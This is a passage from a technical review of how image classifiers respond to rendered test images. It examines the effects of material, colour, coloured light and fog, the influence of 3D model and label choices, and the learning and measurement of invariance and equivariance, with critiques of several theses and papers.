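Gutbier used surfaces that don't clearly belong to another ImageNet class. ConvNeXt-Large's accuracy was 49% with the original materials, 42% with glossy yellow paint, 39% with neon green, 38% with white, 32% with brushed metal and 25% with a black-and-white checkerboard.

Each score averages over the same objects, scenes, lights and viewpoints, so the comparison is fair. Plain paint removes the original texture and lowers the score by 7 to 11 points. The checkerboard also removes it but adds strong edges unrelated to the object's shape, and lowers the score by 24 points. Missing texture therefore seems less harmful than a conflicting pattern.

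Leinberger's material results come from about 160 objects seen from the front:

| Material | DINOv2, large | DINOv3, large | CLIP, large | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8% | 44.4% | 41.9% | 18.8% |
| Wood | 41.9% | 41.3% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Camouflage | 34.4% | 27.5% | 21.3% | 3.1% |
| Random noise | 32.5% | 28.8% | 18.1% | 4.4% |
| Titanium | 27.5% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 9.4% |
| Glass | 22.5% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 3.1% |

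DINOv2 and CLIP had similar scores with the original materials, but replacing them with wood lowered DINOv2's score by about 2 points and CLIP's by 13. This difference is probably too large to be chance, and it suggests that CLIP relied more on surface material. The drop for DINOv2 may be small partly because many of the objects, such as benches, cabinets and guitars, are often wooden anyway.

Both DINO models did worst on glass objects, but glass also lets the background show through and can make an object's outline nearly disappear. People might also find some of these objects hard to recognise, so a human comparison is needed before attributing the glass scores to failures of the classifier alone.

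### Plain colours

Across the nine colours of worn plastic in Leinberger's Multi-Color set, accuracy varied by only 2.1 percentage points for the large DINOv2 model, 3.1 for CLIP and 4.0 for DINOv3. ResNet-50's accuracy varied more, from 8.9% on cyan objects to 15.3% on black ones.

All the categories in the set are man-made, and chairs and buses come in many colours. The result may not hold for a lemon or a flamingo, whose colours help to identify them.

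The large loss that the thesis attributes to missing texture mostly disappears when both scores cover the same five views:

| Model | Original materials | Nine plastics |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 32.6% | 30.7% |
| DINOv3, large | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The two columns come from separate rendering runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Plain plastic seems to have hardly reduced recognition of these objects. Leinberger's view-by-view comparison also shows no substantial difference for the larger models.

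Gutbier's 7-to-11-point loss from plain paint is larger, perhaps because that set includes bananas, which have a typical colour. Glossy or neon paint may also be more disruptive than worn plastic. Many of Leinberger's 3D models may also have had simple surfaces to begin with, so plastic would have removed less detail.

#### DINOv3's missing middle

The medium-sized DINOv3 model's result on the Multi-Color set looks strange. It scored only 8.2%, while the small model scored 15.0% and the large one 36.6%. The medium-sized model scored 26.8% on the Multi-Factor set.

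Leinberger suggests that the small model relies on coarse shapes, the medium model learned to rely on texture, and the large model has enough capacity to use both. Leinberger also considers a problem in the medium model's original training.

Neither explanation fits well with the model's score of 10.0% on objects with their *original* materials in the Multi-Color set. Those images keep their texture, as do the baseline images of the Multi-Factor set, on which the model scored 31.9%. If the model depended on texture, its accuracy should have recovered on the textured Multi-Color images, so plain colours can't be the main cause of the collapse.

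A fault in the evaluation seems more likely, such as a preprocessing error or a mismatch between the stored embeddings and the model. Rerunning the medium model on the original-material images from both sets would quickly test this. Until then, the 8.2% is weak evidence that medium-sized models have a special problem with texture.

### Coloured light

Every model that *PUG* tested scored below 20% on the lighting images in PUG: ImageNet. Swin scored highest, at 19.1%, while CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 4.3%. The paper's main text calls the factor light intensity, but the settings are white and six strong colours: red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow.

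The opera house setting, and not only the coloured light, probably lowers the scores on these images. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 4.3% across all the lighting images, one seventh of which have white light. Even if it failed on every coloured image, its accuracy under white light was at most 7 × 4.3%, or about 30%. It scored 50.6% on the size images, which use the salt flat. If those are a fair baseline, accuracy fell by at least 20 points without any coloured light.

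It is also unclear whether people could see the objects. The paper's documentation describes the animals in two of its other datasets as easily identifiable, but has no such description for PUG: ImageNet. According to the documentation, the quality of the downloaded 3D models varies, and nobody specifically removed images in which something blocks the object. In a dark opera house under pure blue light, people might not be able to see much of an object.

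The dataset's files list the scene and light for every image, so researchers could easily show people a sample of the opera-house images under each colour of light, then score the classifiers only on images whose objects people can name. Without this check, the low scores are poor evidence that classifiers are unusually sensitive to coloured light.

The Bamberg results make that interpretation less likely. In Gutbier's set, ConvNeXt-Large scored 40% under white light, 38% under green, 37% under red and 35% under blue. In Leinberger's set, the large DINOv2 model scored between 43.8% and 48.1% under all six lights. ResNet-50 was more sensitive, falling from 18.8% in natural light to 10.0% in red.

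The worst colour differs between the tests, which is unsurprising given how coloured light works. In a simplified model, each of a pixel's three colour channels, red, green and blue, follows this rule:

brightness in a channel = light in that channel × share that the surface reflects

The effect of a light's colour depends on both the object and what is behind it. Suppose a banana reflects 90% of red light and 20% of blue, and the grey floor beneath it reflects 50% of both. The banana is brighter than the floor under pure red light (90% against 50%) but darker under pure blue light (20% against 50%). If the floor also reflected 90% of red light, the banana's outline would nearly vanish under the red light.

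Pure red, green and blue lights also leave two of the three channels dark. Gutbier turned off automatic exposure, so the coloured scenes were probably darker than the white ones, and brightness could explain some of the five-point range. But darkness may not do much harm, since the large DINOv2 and DINOv3 models and ResNet-50 all scored best under Leinberger's dim light.

Leinberger's explanation is that dim light hides distracting detail and leaves a clear silhouette. ResNet-50's better results with black plastic fit this idea. But the gains over natural light are only about seven, one and four objects out of 160, so they could be due to chance.

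### Why would fog help?

Fog raised the accuracy of all eight networks in Gutbier's test. ConvNeXt-Large, for example, went from about 36% to about 40%. Gutbier suggests that the fog hid the background more than the object, which stood closer to the camera.

The physics makes this plausible. In even fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from distance *d* is:

share = exp(−βd)

Here β measures the thickness of the fog. With β = 0.05 per metre, 90% of the light from an object 2 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 8% from a wall 50 metres away, so the fog works a little like a plain backdrop.

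This also explains why fog is harmful in other tests. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs, adds fog to finished pictures without using the distance to each object, so the fog obscures the object and the background alike. Fog also hides an object that is far away, and it made landing harder for Salman and colleagues' simulated drone.

The agreement between Gutbier's eight networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all given images of the same 28 3D models. The lighting also affected how thick the fog looked.

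Leinberger found smaller gains for two of the three models in the thesis's fog comparison. With fog, the large DINOv2 model recognised about three more objects out of 160, the large DINOv3 model seven more and ResNet-50 one more. All three differences could be due to chance. The test also used the plain default map, which had hardly any clutter for fog to hide, so fog could do little to help.

Gutbier's full factorial set contains every scene with and without fog, so it could directly test whether fog helps by hiding clutter. If it does, the gain should be largest in the quarry and the city square and smallest on the salt plain. A similar gain in every scene would point to another cause, such as fog changing the object's own brightness and contrast. Because the fog's visible thickness varied, the comparison should include only pairs of images in which the object remains clear.

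## How do the choice of object classes and 3D models affect the result?

A renderer can only draw a particular 3D model of a mug, so a classifier's score for "mug" depends on how well made and how typical that model is, as well as on how hard mugs are to recognise. This problem affects ImageNet's test photographs less, because there are 50 for each class and they mostly show different objects. The rendered tests described so far have between one and five 3D models for most classes.

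### Easy poses on a white background

Before varying anything, Leclerc and colleagues rendered their objects in simple poses on a plain white background and gave the images to ResNet-18. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of each class. The table shows eight of their 16 classes.

| Object | Rendered, easy pose | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
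| Lemon | 100% | 76% |
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |

The difference between renderings and photographs varies widely by object, although the averages of the two columns are close, at 69% and 66%. For the bowl, the gap is 66 points. ResNet-18 recognised six objects more often in the renderings, so an artificial look doesn't by itself prevent recognition. Photographs can also be difficult, since a real lemon may be sliced or half hidden under other fruit.

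The bowl's low score has at least three possible explanations. The 3D model may look unlike most bowls. The labels may be ambiguous, because ImageNet has "mixing bowl" and "soup bowl" but no plain "bowl", and an empty bowl could be either. Or ResNet-18 may rely on the food and the table that usually appear in photographs of bowls. Rendering several other bowls, accepting both labels and filling the bowl with soup would test these explanations separately.

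The mug has a similar labelling problem, because ImageNet has both "coffee mug" and "cup". Leclerc and colleagues call the scores in this check reasonable, which is fair for the lemon but not for the bowl or the mug.

### What a low baseline does to a measured effect

When baseline accuracy on an object is low, it has little room to fall, so red light could seem to affect the mug much less than the lemon.

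The following invented results, for 100 images of each object, allow a comparison of three ways to measure the effect.

| | Lemon | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in white light | 100 | 13 |
| Correct in both lights | 50 | 5 |
| Correct only in red light | 0 | 2 |
| Absolute drop | 50 points | 6 points |
| Relative drop | 50% | 46% |
| Loss among images first recognised | 50% | 62% |

The absolute drop measures how many extra errors red light causes in this set of images. The relative drop is better for comparing objects with different baselines, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is small. If the classifier got one more mug right in red light, the relative drop would fall from 46% to 38%.

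The last measure ignores images that the classifier got wrong to begin with. Leclerc and colleagues used it when they covered objects in animal skins. Accuracy on the mug and the bowl was low even without the skins, so an average absolute drop in accuracy would have understated the effect of the skins.

Testing only on images the classifier initially recognised gives most of the weight to easy objects, since the lemon contributes 100 images here and the mug only 13. It also includes some images that the classifier got right by luck and would get wrong after almost any change. If moving the camera by one degree already loses 20% of the correct answers, a 62% loss under red light is less striking.

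### Where the 3D models come from

Researchers often choose 3D models based on price and availability. Leinberger chose ShapeNet because it is free and covers many categories, while good models from elsewhere would have cost money or taken too long to collect by hand.

| Source | Main advantage | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeNet | Free and sorted into categories | Many models have simple shapes and plain surfaces |
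| Sketchfab | Very wide choice, some of it excellent | Quality, scale and style vary from one maker to the next |
| Objaverse | About 800,000 models from Sketchfab in one collection | Needs sorting and checking by class |
| Scans of real objects | Match an object that exists | Shiny and transparent surfaces scan badly |
| Game engine marketplaces | Detailed materials, ready to render | Uneven choice of classes, and licences that may restrict AI research |

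Scanned objects need work too. Leclerc and colleagues used 19 models, some from the YCB set of household objects made for robotics research and the rest scanned from objects they bought on Amazon. Ordinary scanning, which builds a model from photographs, can't measure how metallic or reflective a surface is, and it tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. If a scan records a white highlight on a hammer's head, the highlight stays in place when the program moves the lamp, which would spoil a test of lighting. The team adjusted the surfaces by hand to make them more realistic.

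A 3D model can also be well made but not typical of its class. Their two drills were toys, so even a perfect scan of one would not represent a typical drill. Selecting models by visual quality, as Alcorn and colleagues did when they kept the best 30 of about a hundred, doesn't address this.

### Matching 3D models to labels

ShapeNet's categories are broader than ImageNet's labels. A ShapeNet "chair" may be a folding chair, a rocking chair or a barber chair in ImageNet. Leinberger therefore gave every 3D model one exact ImageNet label and also grouped the ImageNet labels by ShapeNet category.

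If *y* is the correct label, ŷ is the classifier's first answer and φ is the function that assigns a label to its category, the two kinds of correct answer are:

exact label: ŷ = y

broad class: φ(ŷ) = φ(y)

If a classifier calls a folding chair a barber chair, the answer is wrong when scored by exact label but right when scored by broad class. On the Multi-Factor set, the large DINOv2 model scored 38.6% for exact labels and 52.7% for broad classes.

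Only part of that 14-point difference comes from near misses. The percentages for single settings are consistent with a total of 160 images for the exact label but only 149 for the broad class. Eleven 3D models (three faucets, three skateboards, three sofas and two earphones) are listed with the number 000 instead of a proper label, which matches the 11 missing images. ImageNet's class 0 is the tench, a fish. If the exact score counts these images as errors, as seems likely, even a perfect classifier could reach only 93%. Without them, DINOv2's exact score would be about 41%, and the difference between the two scores would be about 11 points.

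The groups can also be too broad or too narrow. For example, "airship" counts as a correct answer for a fighter jet, and one of the three chairs is a toilet seat, but "cup" doesn't count for a mug. All three cans are labelled with the class number for "pop bottle".

Using only the classifier's most probable label can also hide the fact that it favoured the correct group. Suppose it assigns a picture of a chair a probability of 0.2 for each of three kinds of chair and 0.3 for "crutch". The most probable label is "crutch", which is wrong as both a specific label and a group, although the chair labels add up to 0.6. Adding the probabilities within each group before choosing the highest would avoid this.

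#### An average distorted by cabinets

For each category, Leinberger divides broad-class accuracy by exact-label accuracy. The average of these ratios is 1.88 on the Multi-Factor set and 1.40 on the plastic objects of the Multi-Color set. Leinberger concludes that the gap between the two accuracies narrows when objects lose their natural textures.

Cabinets raise the first average considerably. Their accuracy rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, a ratio the thesis gives as 15, and without them the average is 1.62. In the Multi-Color set, cabinets have no ratio because their exact score is zero. When Leinberger calculates the ratio for each classifier instead of each category, it averages 1.418 in both sets. The narrowing is therefore doubtful. This is the low-baseline problem again, since the cabinet ratio is calculated by dividing by a near-zero score.

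### Pianos and cabinets

The next table gives average accuracy across the 45 combinations of network and scoring method that Leinberger tested. The first two columns come from the Multi-Factor set and the last from the Multi-Color set.

| Category | Exact label | Broad class | Exact label, plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 62.8% | 69.6% | 36.0% |
| Microwave | 37.4% | 37.4% | 3.8% |
| Laptop | 34.7% | 61.2% | 44.0% |
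| Clock | 28.1% | 67.1% | 8.8% |
| Car | 8.6% | 49.1% | 14.5% |
| Pistol | 8.6% | 8.6% | 34.6% |
| Knife | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| Bus | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Cabinet | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

For clocks, cars and laptops, much of the difficulty comes from the labels. One clock has the label "analog clock" and the other two "wall clock", although a clock can be both. ImageNet also has separate labels for laptops and notebook computers, which many people couldn't tell apart.

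Broad-class scoring barely improves the results for the cabinets, but their labels may still be part of the problem. All three cabinet models are labelled "china cabinet", which usually means a cabinet with glass doors and dishes inside. The broad class adds file cabinets and medicine cabinets, but not ImageNet's "wardrobe" or "chiffonier" (a chest of drawers), either of which might be a sensible answer for a plain wooden cabinet. The knives have a similar problem, because their ImageNet class number is the one for "letter opener". All three buses are labelled as school buses, but classifiers rarely chose any bus label for them, so the 3D models themselves are worth checking.

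Leinberger's explanation is that pianos, guitars and helmets have distinctive rigid shapes that stay recognizable when material and light change, while recognizing buses, trains and cabinets depends more on texture and context. Leinberger also observes that strong and weak classifiers mostly succeed on the same categories, and takes this as indirect evidence against faults in the evaluation or a biased choice of objects. This agreement isn't evidence against either problem, because every classifier saw the same three cabinets with the same label, so a poor 3D model or a wrong label would make them all fail together.

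The choice of viewpoint also affects the ranking. In the Multi-Factor set, 17 of the 21 images of each object show it from the front, whereas the Multi-Color set gives five views equal weight. Pistols scored four times as high in the Multi-Color set, even though they were rendered as coloured plastic. From the front, little more than a pistol's muzzle may be visible. Microwaves scored lower in the Multi-Color set, probably because the door is on the front and the other sides look like a plain box. The change of material also contributes to these differences, but it can hardly explain why pistols became easier to classify.

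Pianos may well be easier to recognise than cabinets, but the 63-point gap in exact-label accuracy also depends on the three 3D models used, the choice of label and the choice of front view. A fairer comparison would use more models of each object, accept every label that people consider correct and average over the same range of views for both.

### Clues that give the class away

Shortcuts such as "green hills mean sheep" can arise in rendered datasets too. If the only red vehicle is a pickup, a classifier trained on the renderings can learn "red means pickup" and ignore the shape.

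Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took steps to prevent this in *UEVAVD*. They used AirSim to build a dataset for drones that choose where to fly to see a partly hidden vehicle better. It has five types of vehicle: a hatchback, a pickup, a sports car, a sedan and an SUV. They gave the other four the same colours and textures as the sports car, and made all the vehicles face the same way. They placed each type at 30 locations, among buildings or trees, and photographed it from a grid of 605 camera positions above, producing 90,750 images. Each image was cropped to a square centred on the vehicle.

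Matching the surfaces removes one unwanted clue, but each type still has only one 3D model. The "SUV" is always the same SUV, so a classifier could identify it by an unusual roof rack or wheel without learning what SUVs have in common. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier on unobstructed views of the five vehicles. In their main setting, the final identification by a drone using their best method was correct about 61% of the time at new locations, compared with 20% for guessing. Testing at new locations shows that the result doesn't depend on familiar surroundings, but not whether the classifier would recognise a different SUV. That would require several models of each type, with some kept out of training.

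Location can also be a clue to the vehicle type. In the dataset, each vehicle type has its own location numbering. If the numbers refer to different places for different types, a classifier trained on those scenes could associate the SUV with a particular row of trees. Placing every vehicle at the same locations prevents this.

A classifier trained only on photographs can't learn such accidental patterns from a rendered dataset, but it may have learned similar clues from its photographs. Whether to remove those clues from the rendered images depends on the purpose of the test. Painting a school bus grey helps show whether a classifier can recognise the bus by its shape, but a test of everyday recognition should leave it yellow.

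### Choosing models and reporting results

Several 3D models per class are needed to separate a hard class from an odd model. Suppose accuracy varies between models of the same class with a standard deviation of 30 points. The margin of error for the class average, from the choice of models alone, is then roughly 1.96 × 30/√m, where *m* is the number of models:

| 3D models per class | Approximate margin of error |
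|---|---|
| 3 | ±34 points |
| 10 | ±19 points |
| 30 | ±11 points |

Rendering more images of the same models doesn't reduce this margin, and neither does testing more classifiers on them. With a limited budget, testing a few classes with ten models each can therefore give more precise results for each class than testing about 50 classes with three each, unless only the average over all classes matters.

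People should check every 3D model before it is used to test a classifier. They can view the object in an easy pose on a plain background, name it in their own words, and then mark all the ImageNet labels that fit. Naming the object catches poor or strange models, and marking the labels would probably have caught the knives labelled as letter openers. Dropping a model because one classifier fails on it is riskier, since this favours that classifier and may remove the failures the test was meant to find.

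Listing the most common wrong answers for each 3D model is another easy check. When Leclerc and colleagues covered a pitcher in various animal skins, the most common answer was "vase", whereas for most other objects the answers matched the skin. They suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape. This particular pitcher may also just look like a vase, and testing a second one with a larger spout and handle would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

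Results should list the baseline accuracy and the drop in accuracy for each 3D model, next to a small picture of the model and its accepted labels. A class average of 50% could mean that the classifier recognises every mug half the time, or that it always recognises two mugs and never the other two. In the second case, the pictures may show why it misses those two.

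## How is invariance learned, and how can it be measured inside a network?

Most classifiers in the earlier tests had learned from huge collections of photographs. If one recognises an elephant in a museum, it may have learned to ignore backgrounds, or it may have seen elephants in museums. Training a new network on rendered images can separate these explanations, because the researcher decides which animals the network sees and where.

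The usual method is to withhold some pictures from training and test the network on them. If the training pictures show elephants and penguins on roads and in museums but never on a beach, a beach is an unseen level of the background factor. If they also show penguins on beaches, but elephants only on roads and in museums, an elephant on a beach is an unseen combination of levels that the network has seen separately.

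A network can fail on an unseen combination of object and background even when the background appeared in training. If every beach in its training pictures came with a penguin, the network may learn to label any beach picture "penguin", and it will then misclassify every elephant on a beach.

### Cars from missing angles

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify both a car's model and the direction it was viewed from. Their Biased-Cars dataset has about 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models. The azimuth runs from 0 to 90 degrees, roughly from front to side, and they divided it into five 18-degree ranges, which gives 25 combinations of model and view. Paint, buildings, light and distance also vary, and trees or pedestrians sometimes hide part of the car.

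They withheld five combinations of car and view, with each car and each view appearing in exactly one of them. They then trained networks on different subsets of the other 20, in which every car and every view appeared equally often. Every training set had 3,400 images, so ten combinations would get 340 images each and 20 would get 170. If the total had grown with the number of combinations, a better score could have come from either the extra combinations or the extra images.

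As the number of training combinations grew, ResNet-18 did much better on the withheld combinations and somewhat worse on new pictures of the ones it had trained on. Madan and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't print the percentages. The pattern held for five convolutional architectures and for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

Their combined score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies, √(car accuracy × view accuracy). A network that always names the view correctly but names the car correctly only 25% of the time would score 50%. The combined score rose steadily with more combinations, but the two separate accuracies did not always rise. Only car accuracy is directly relevant to viewpoint invariance.

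Part of the improvement probably comes from making a shortcut less useful. The shortcut is to guess the car from the view alone. If each view appears in training with *k* of the five cars, this guess is right for 1/*k* of the training pictures, which is 50% with two cars per view and 25% with four. It is always wrong on the withheld pictures, because the correct car never appeared in that view during training. Adding combinations lowers the shortcut's training accuracy even if the number of pictures stays the same.

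Adding views also tends to put some training views closer to the withheld ones, which could by itself raise accuracy. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the views closest to the withheld ones and then added more distant views, and accuracy still rose.

They also tested the networks on a range of views not seen in training, from the side of the car to its back. Networks trained on more combinations of car and angle again named the cars more accurately, so variety helped with unfamiliar angles as well as with new pairings of familiar cars and angles.

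This is more encouraging than Alcorn and colleagues' retraining of AlexNet, where training on 30 objects in odd poses barely helped with seven others. But the tasks differ a lot. In Biased-Cars, the network was trained on the same car from other angles, and all five cars have similar shapes.

#### One network or two

One network can learn to identify both the car and the view, with shared layers that split only at the end, or two separate networks can learn one task each. The shared network did as well as the separate ones or slightly better on combinations of car and view from the training set, but the separate networks did far better on combinations withheld from training.

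The separate networks did much better on the withheld combinations even when they had one eighth as many units as a widened shared network, so their advantage doesn't come from greater total size. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has only one task, so it doesn't face this problem, but a drone that has to report both a vehicle's type and its heading might.

### Units that respond to a car from any side

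A unit, or artificial neuron, produces one number for each picture. Madan and colleagues averaged each unit's responses for every combination and scaled the averages from 0 to 1. Call the result aᵢⱼ, where *i* is the car and *j* is the view. The car with the highest average response is the unit's preferred car, *i\**. Two scores then describe how the unit responds:

selectivity: S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

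invariance: I = 1 − (maxⱼ aᵢ\*ⱼ − minⱼ aᵢ\*ⱼ)

Here â is the average response to the preferred car and ā is the average response to the other cars. The specialisation score is √(S × I).

For example, suppose a unit responds to a Ford Thunderbird with 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 from the five views, and to other cars with 0.1 on average. Its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 and its invariance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so its specialisation is also 0.8. Another unit responds with 1 to the Thunderbird from the front and with 0 to its other views and to all other cars, so it can't detect the Thunderbird from the side. Its selectivity is 1, but its invariance and specialisation are both 0.

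The same formulas, with cars and views swapped, identify units that respond to a particular view regardless of the car. In the final convolutional layer of the shared networks, about half the units favoured cars and half favoured views. A unit can't be both selective for the car and invariant to it, which may be why learning the two tasks together makes specialisation harder.

The median specialisation score and accuracy on the withheld pictures both rose as networks trained on more combinations, and both were higher in the separate networks. This supports the idea that specialised units improve accuracy, but more varied training could also cause both. A more direct test would be to switch off the most specialised units and compare the drop in accuracy with that from switching off an equal number of other units.

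### Animals in new places

In *PUG*, Bordes and colleagues withheld backgrounds, textures and sizes from training instead of viewpoints. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify the 70 animals in PUG: Animals, and it scored over 99% on its training pictures in every run. After training on 50 backgrounds, it identified the animal in about 80% of pictures with the other 14 backgrounds, where guessing would score 1.4%. After training on only 30 backgrounds, it did much worse on the other 34.

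Each animal has a single 3D model, so the 80% applies only to models the network has already seen, shown against new backgrounds. The drop with 30 backgrounds could come from less variety or from fewer training pictures. Each animal has 48 pictures per background, so this network trained on 100,800 pictures instead of 168,000. Biased-Cars keeps the number of images fixed, so it gives cleaner evidence that variety itself matters.

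The researchers then trained the network with only some of the animals shown against every background. The withheld pictures now contained new combinations of animals and backgrounds rather than new backgrounds, and accuracy on them fell. For textures, however, accuracy on the withheld ones improved when the network had been trained on at least ten animals in all four textures.

#### Why would backgrounds and textures differ?

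A network could learn the "beach means penguin" shortcut in both experiments. If only ten animals appear in a museum during training, or only ten appear with a grass texture, the network could treat that background or texture as evidence for one of those ten. That would be wrong for every withheld picture, so the shortcut alone should lower accuracy in both experiments.

The difference may come from what the training data already contained. In the background experiment, every animal had already appeared in 30 or 50 places, which encouraged the network to ignore the background. Adding a few more places for ten animals taught it little and introduced a misleading cue. A network trained only on the original textures can recognise a zebra by its stripes without learning its shape. Showing ten animals in four textures each makes that strategy fail, at least for those ten, and the shape features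 the network learns instead may help it recognise the others.

The two experiments also differ in how many pictures they add. Showing the 14 missing backgrounds for ten animals adds 6,720 pictures to 168,000, or 4%. Showing the three missing textures for ten animals adds 23,040 pictures to 53,760, or 43%. The texture experiment therefore gave the network many more chances to learn from the added variety.

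A fairer comparison would start with a single background for every animal and keep the total number of pictures fixed. If showing ten animals in every background then raised accuracy, the likely explanation would be how much variety there was at the start. If accuracy still fell, backgrounds and textures would probably differ in some more fundamental way.

A network trained on medium-sized animals did well on small and large ones, while a network trained on small animals did worse on the other two sizes. This could be because the medium size is closer to both extremes, or because small animals show less detail.

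### Invariance and equivariance as formulas

Accuracy on withheld pictures shows whether a network copes with a change, but not what happens to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the picture. Let *z(o, a)* be the embedding of object *o* at level *a* of some factor, such as an elephant on a road. When the level changes from *a* to *b*, the two ideal responses are:

invariance: z(o, b) = z(o, a) for every object *o*

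equivariance: z(o, b) = z(o, a) + v, with the same *v* for every object *o*

An invariant embedding stays where it is. An equivariant one moves, but by the same vector *v* whatever the object. (Equivariance can also cover other predictable changes, such as a rotation of the embedding, but the scores below measure only shifts.)

Here is an invented network whose embeddings have just two numbers:

| Object | Road | Museum | Shift |
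|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (1, 4) | (4, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Penguin | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (3, 0) |

Both animals shift by the same vector, so equivariance is perfect. The embedding is not invariant, because each animal moves by 3, which is as far as the elephant is from the penguin. A classifier that outputs "elephant" whenever the second number is above 2.5 still labels all four pictures correctly, so its output is invariant to the background even though the embedding is not.

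If the museum instead shifts both animals by (0, −3), equivariance is still perfect. But the elephant moves to (1, 1), where the penguin on the road was, so the classifier labels it a penguin.

A linear probe computes class scores ℓ = Wz + b. If w₁ and w₂ are the rows of *W* for "elephant" and "penguin", adding a shift v to z changes the elephant score minus the penguin score by (w₁ − w₂) · v. This difference stays the same if v is perpendicular to w₁ − w₂, however long v is.

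### What the equivariance score measures

To measure equivariance, *PUG* compares the shifts Δᵢ and Δⱼ of two objects that undergo the same change, using the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

The final score is the average over many pairs of objects and many changes. A score of 1 means the shifts are parallel, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Bordes and colleagues calculated the score for nine vision-language models from 2023 or earlier, including five versions of CLIP. They also wrote a caption for each picture and measured how the caption's embedding shifted.

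| What changes | Image embeddings | Caption embeddings | Image shift against caption shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Texture | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Size | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Turning the camera around the animal also produced little or no equivariance in the image embeddings.

A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose each object's shift is the sum of a part *v* that all objects share and a part *e* that is peculiar to the object. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the expected score is about:

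‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²)

On this model, 78% of the squared length of a typical background shift is common to all the animals, compared with only 6% for a size shift.

The background score is less impressive than it looks, because images of two animals against the same background share most of their pixels. Suppose each animal covers a different tenth of the picture, and a new background changes every pixel outside the animal by the same amount. Using raw pixels as the embedding, with no network, would give a score of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. A new texture or size mainly changes the animal's own pixels, which differ from one animal to the next. Comparing the 0.78 with scores for raw pixels and an untrained network would show how much of it reflects what the models learned.

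The captions have a similar advantage, since they all follow one template and differ in only a few words. *PUG* suggests this may be one reason they score higher. It also notes that these models' embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, so comparing straight shifts is only a first approximation.

The score can't measure invariance, because it ignores the length of the shifts. Two shifts of (3, 0) score 1, and so do two shifts of (0.01, 0), although the embeddings barely moved in the second case. Shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 3) score 0, although both embeddings moved a long way. For a perfectly invariant embedding, the score is undefined, because a shift of zero has no direction.

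### Does fine-tuning destroy invariance?

Leinberger calculated the same kind of score for the large DINOv2 and CLIP models before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which means further training to name the dataset's 1,000 classes.

| Factor | DINOv2, original | DINOv2, fine-tuned | CLIP, original | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Fog | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
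| Light | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Material | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Viewpoint | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The thesis treats a low score as a sign of invariance and concludes that fine-tuning often destroys invariance. Fine-tuning sharply raises all five scores for DINOv2 but lowers all five for CLIP, so by the same reasoning it made CLIP more invariant.

The reasoning itself is doubtful because the score doesn't measure the size of the shifts. The thesis defines a score of 0 as meaning that the shifts of different objects are unrelated, and unrelated shifts can still be very large. DINOv2's rise from 0.41 to 0.91 shows that its background shifts became more parallel, but not whether their length changed.

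This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the thesis. The original DINOv2 has its lowest score, 0.11, for viewpoint, which Leinberger interprets as high stability, yet viewpoint harms its accuracy more than any other factor. Both results can hold if the embeddings move a long way but in different directions, which would be unsurprising because a new viewpoint changes each object's appearance differently.

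Some networks with low scores may still be invariant. If a network largely ignores the background, the part of the shift shared across objects is small, and the parts specific to each object dominate. Among the eight networks compared in the thesis, those with lower background scores tended to be more accurate on the renderings. The fine-tuned DINOv2 is an exception, with the highest background score and one of the highest accuracies.

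#### The accuracies

If fine-tuning destroyed something recognition depends on, accuracy on the renderings should fall. The next table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy on the Multi-Factor set. "Medium" is the size the developers call "base", or B.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 24.7% | 20.7% | −4.0 |
| DINOv2, medium | 31.7% | 29.1% | −2.6 |
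| DINOv2, large | 38.6% | 36.1% | −2.5 |
| Swin, medium | 20.2% | 21.4% | +1.2 |
| CLIP, medium | 8.6% | 25.7% | +17.1 |
| CLIP, large | 17.4% | 34.4% | +17.0 |

DINOv2's performance seems to suffer slightly. All three sizes lost accuracy, including on the Multi-Color set. The large model's accuracy also became more uneven, with the gap between its best and worst levels growing by about nine points for material and seven for viewpoint. The gap for fog hardly changed, although the equivariance score had more than tripled.

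Even in DINOv2, the information about the class was still in the embedding after fine-tuning, but the nearest-neighbour method made less use of it. According to Leinberger, a linear probe on the features of the fine-tuned medium model scored 31.6%, almost the same as the original model's 31.7% with nearest neighbours.

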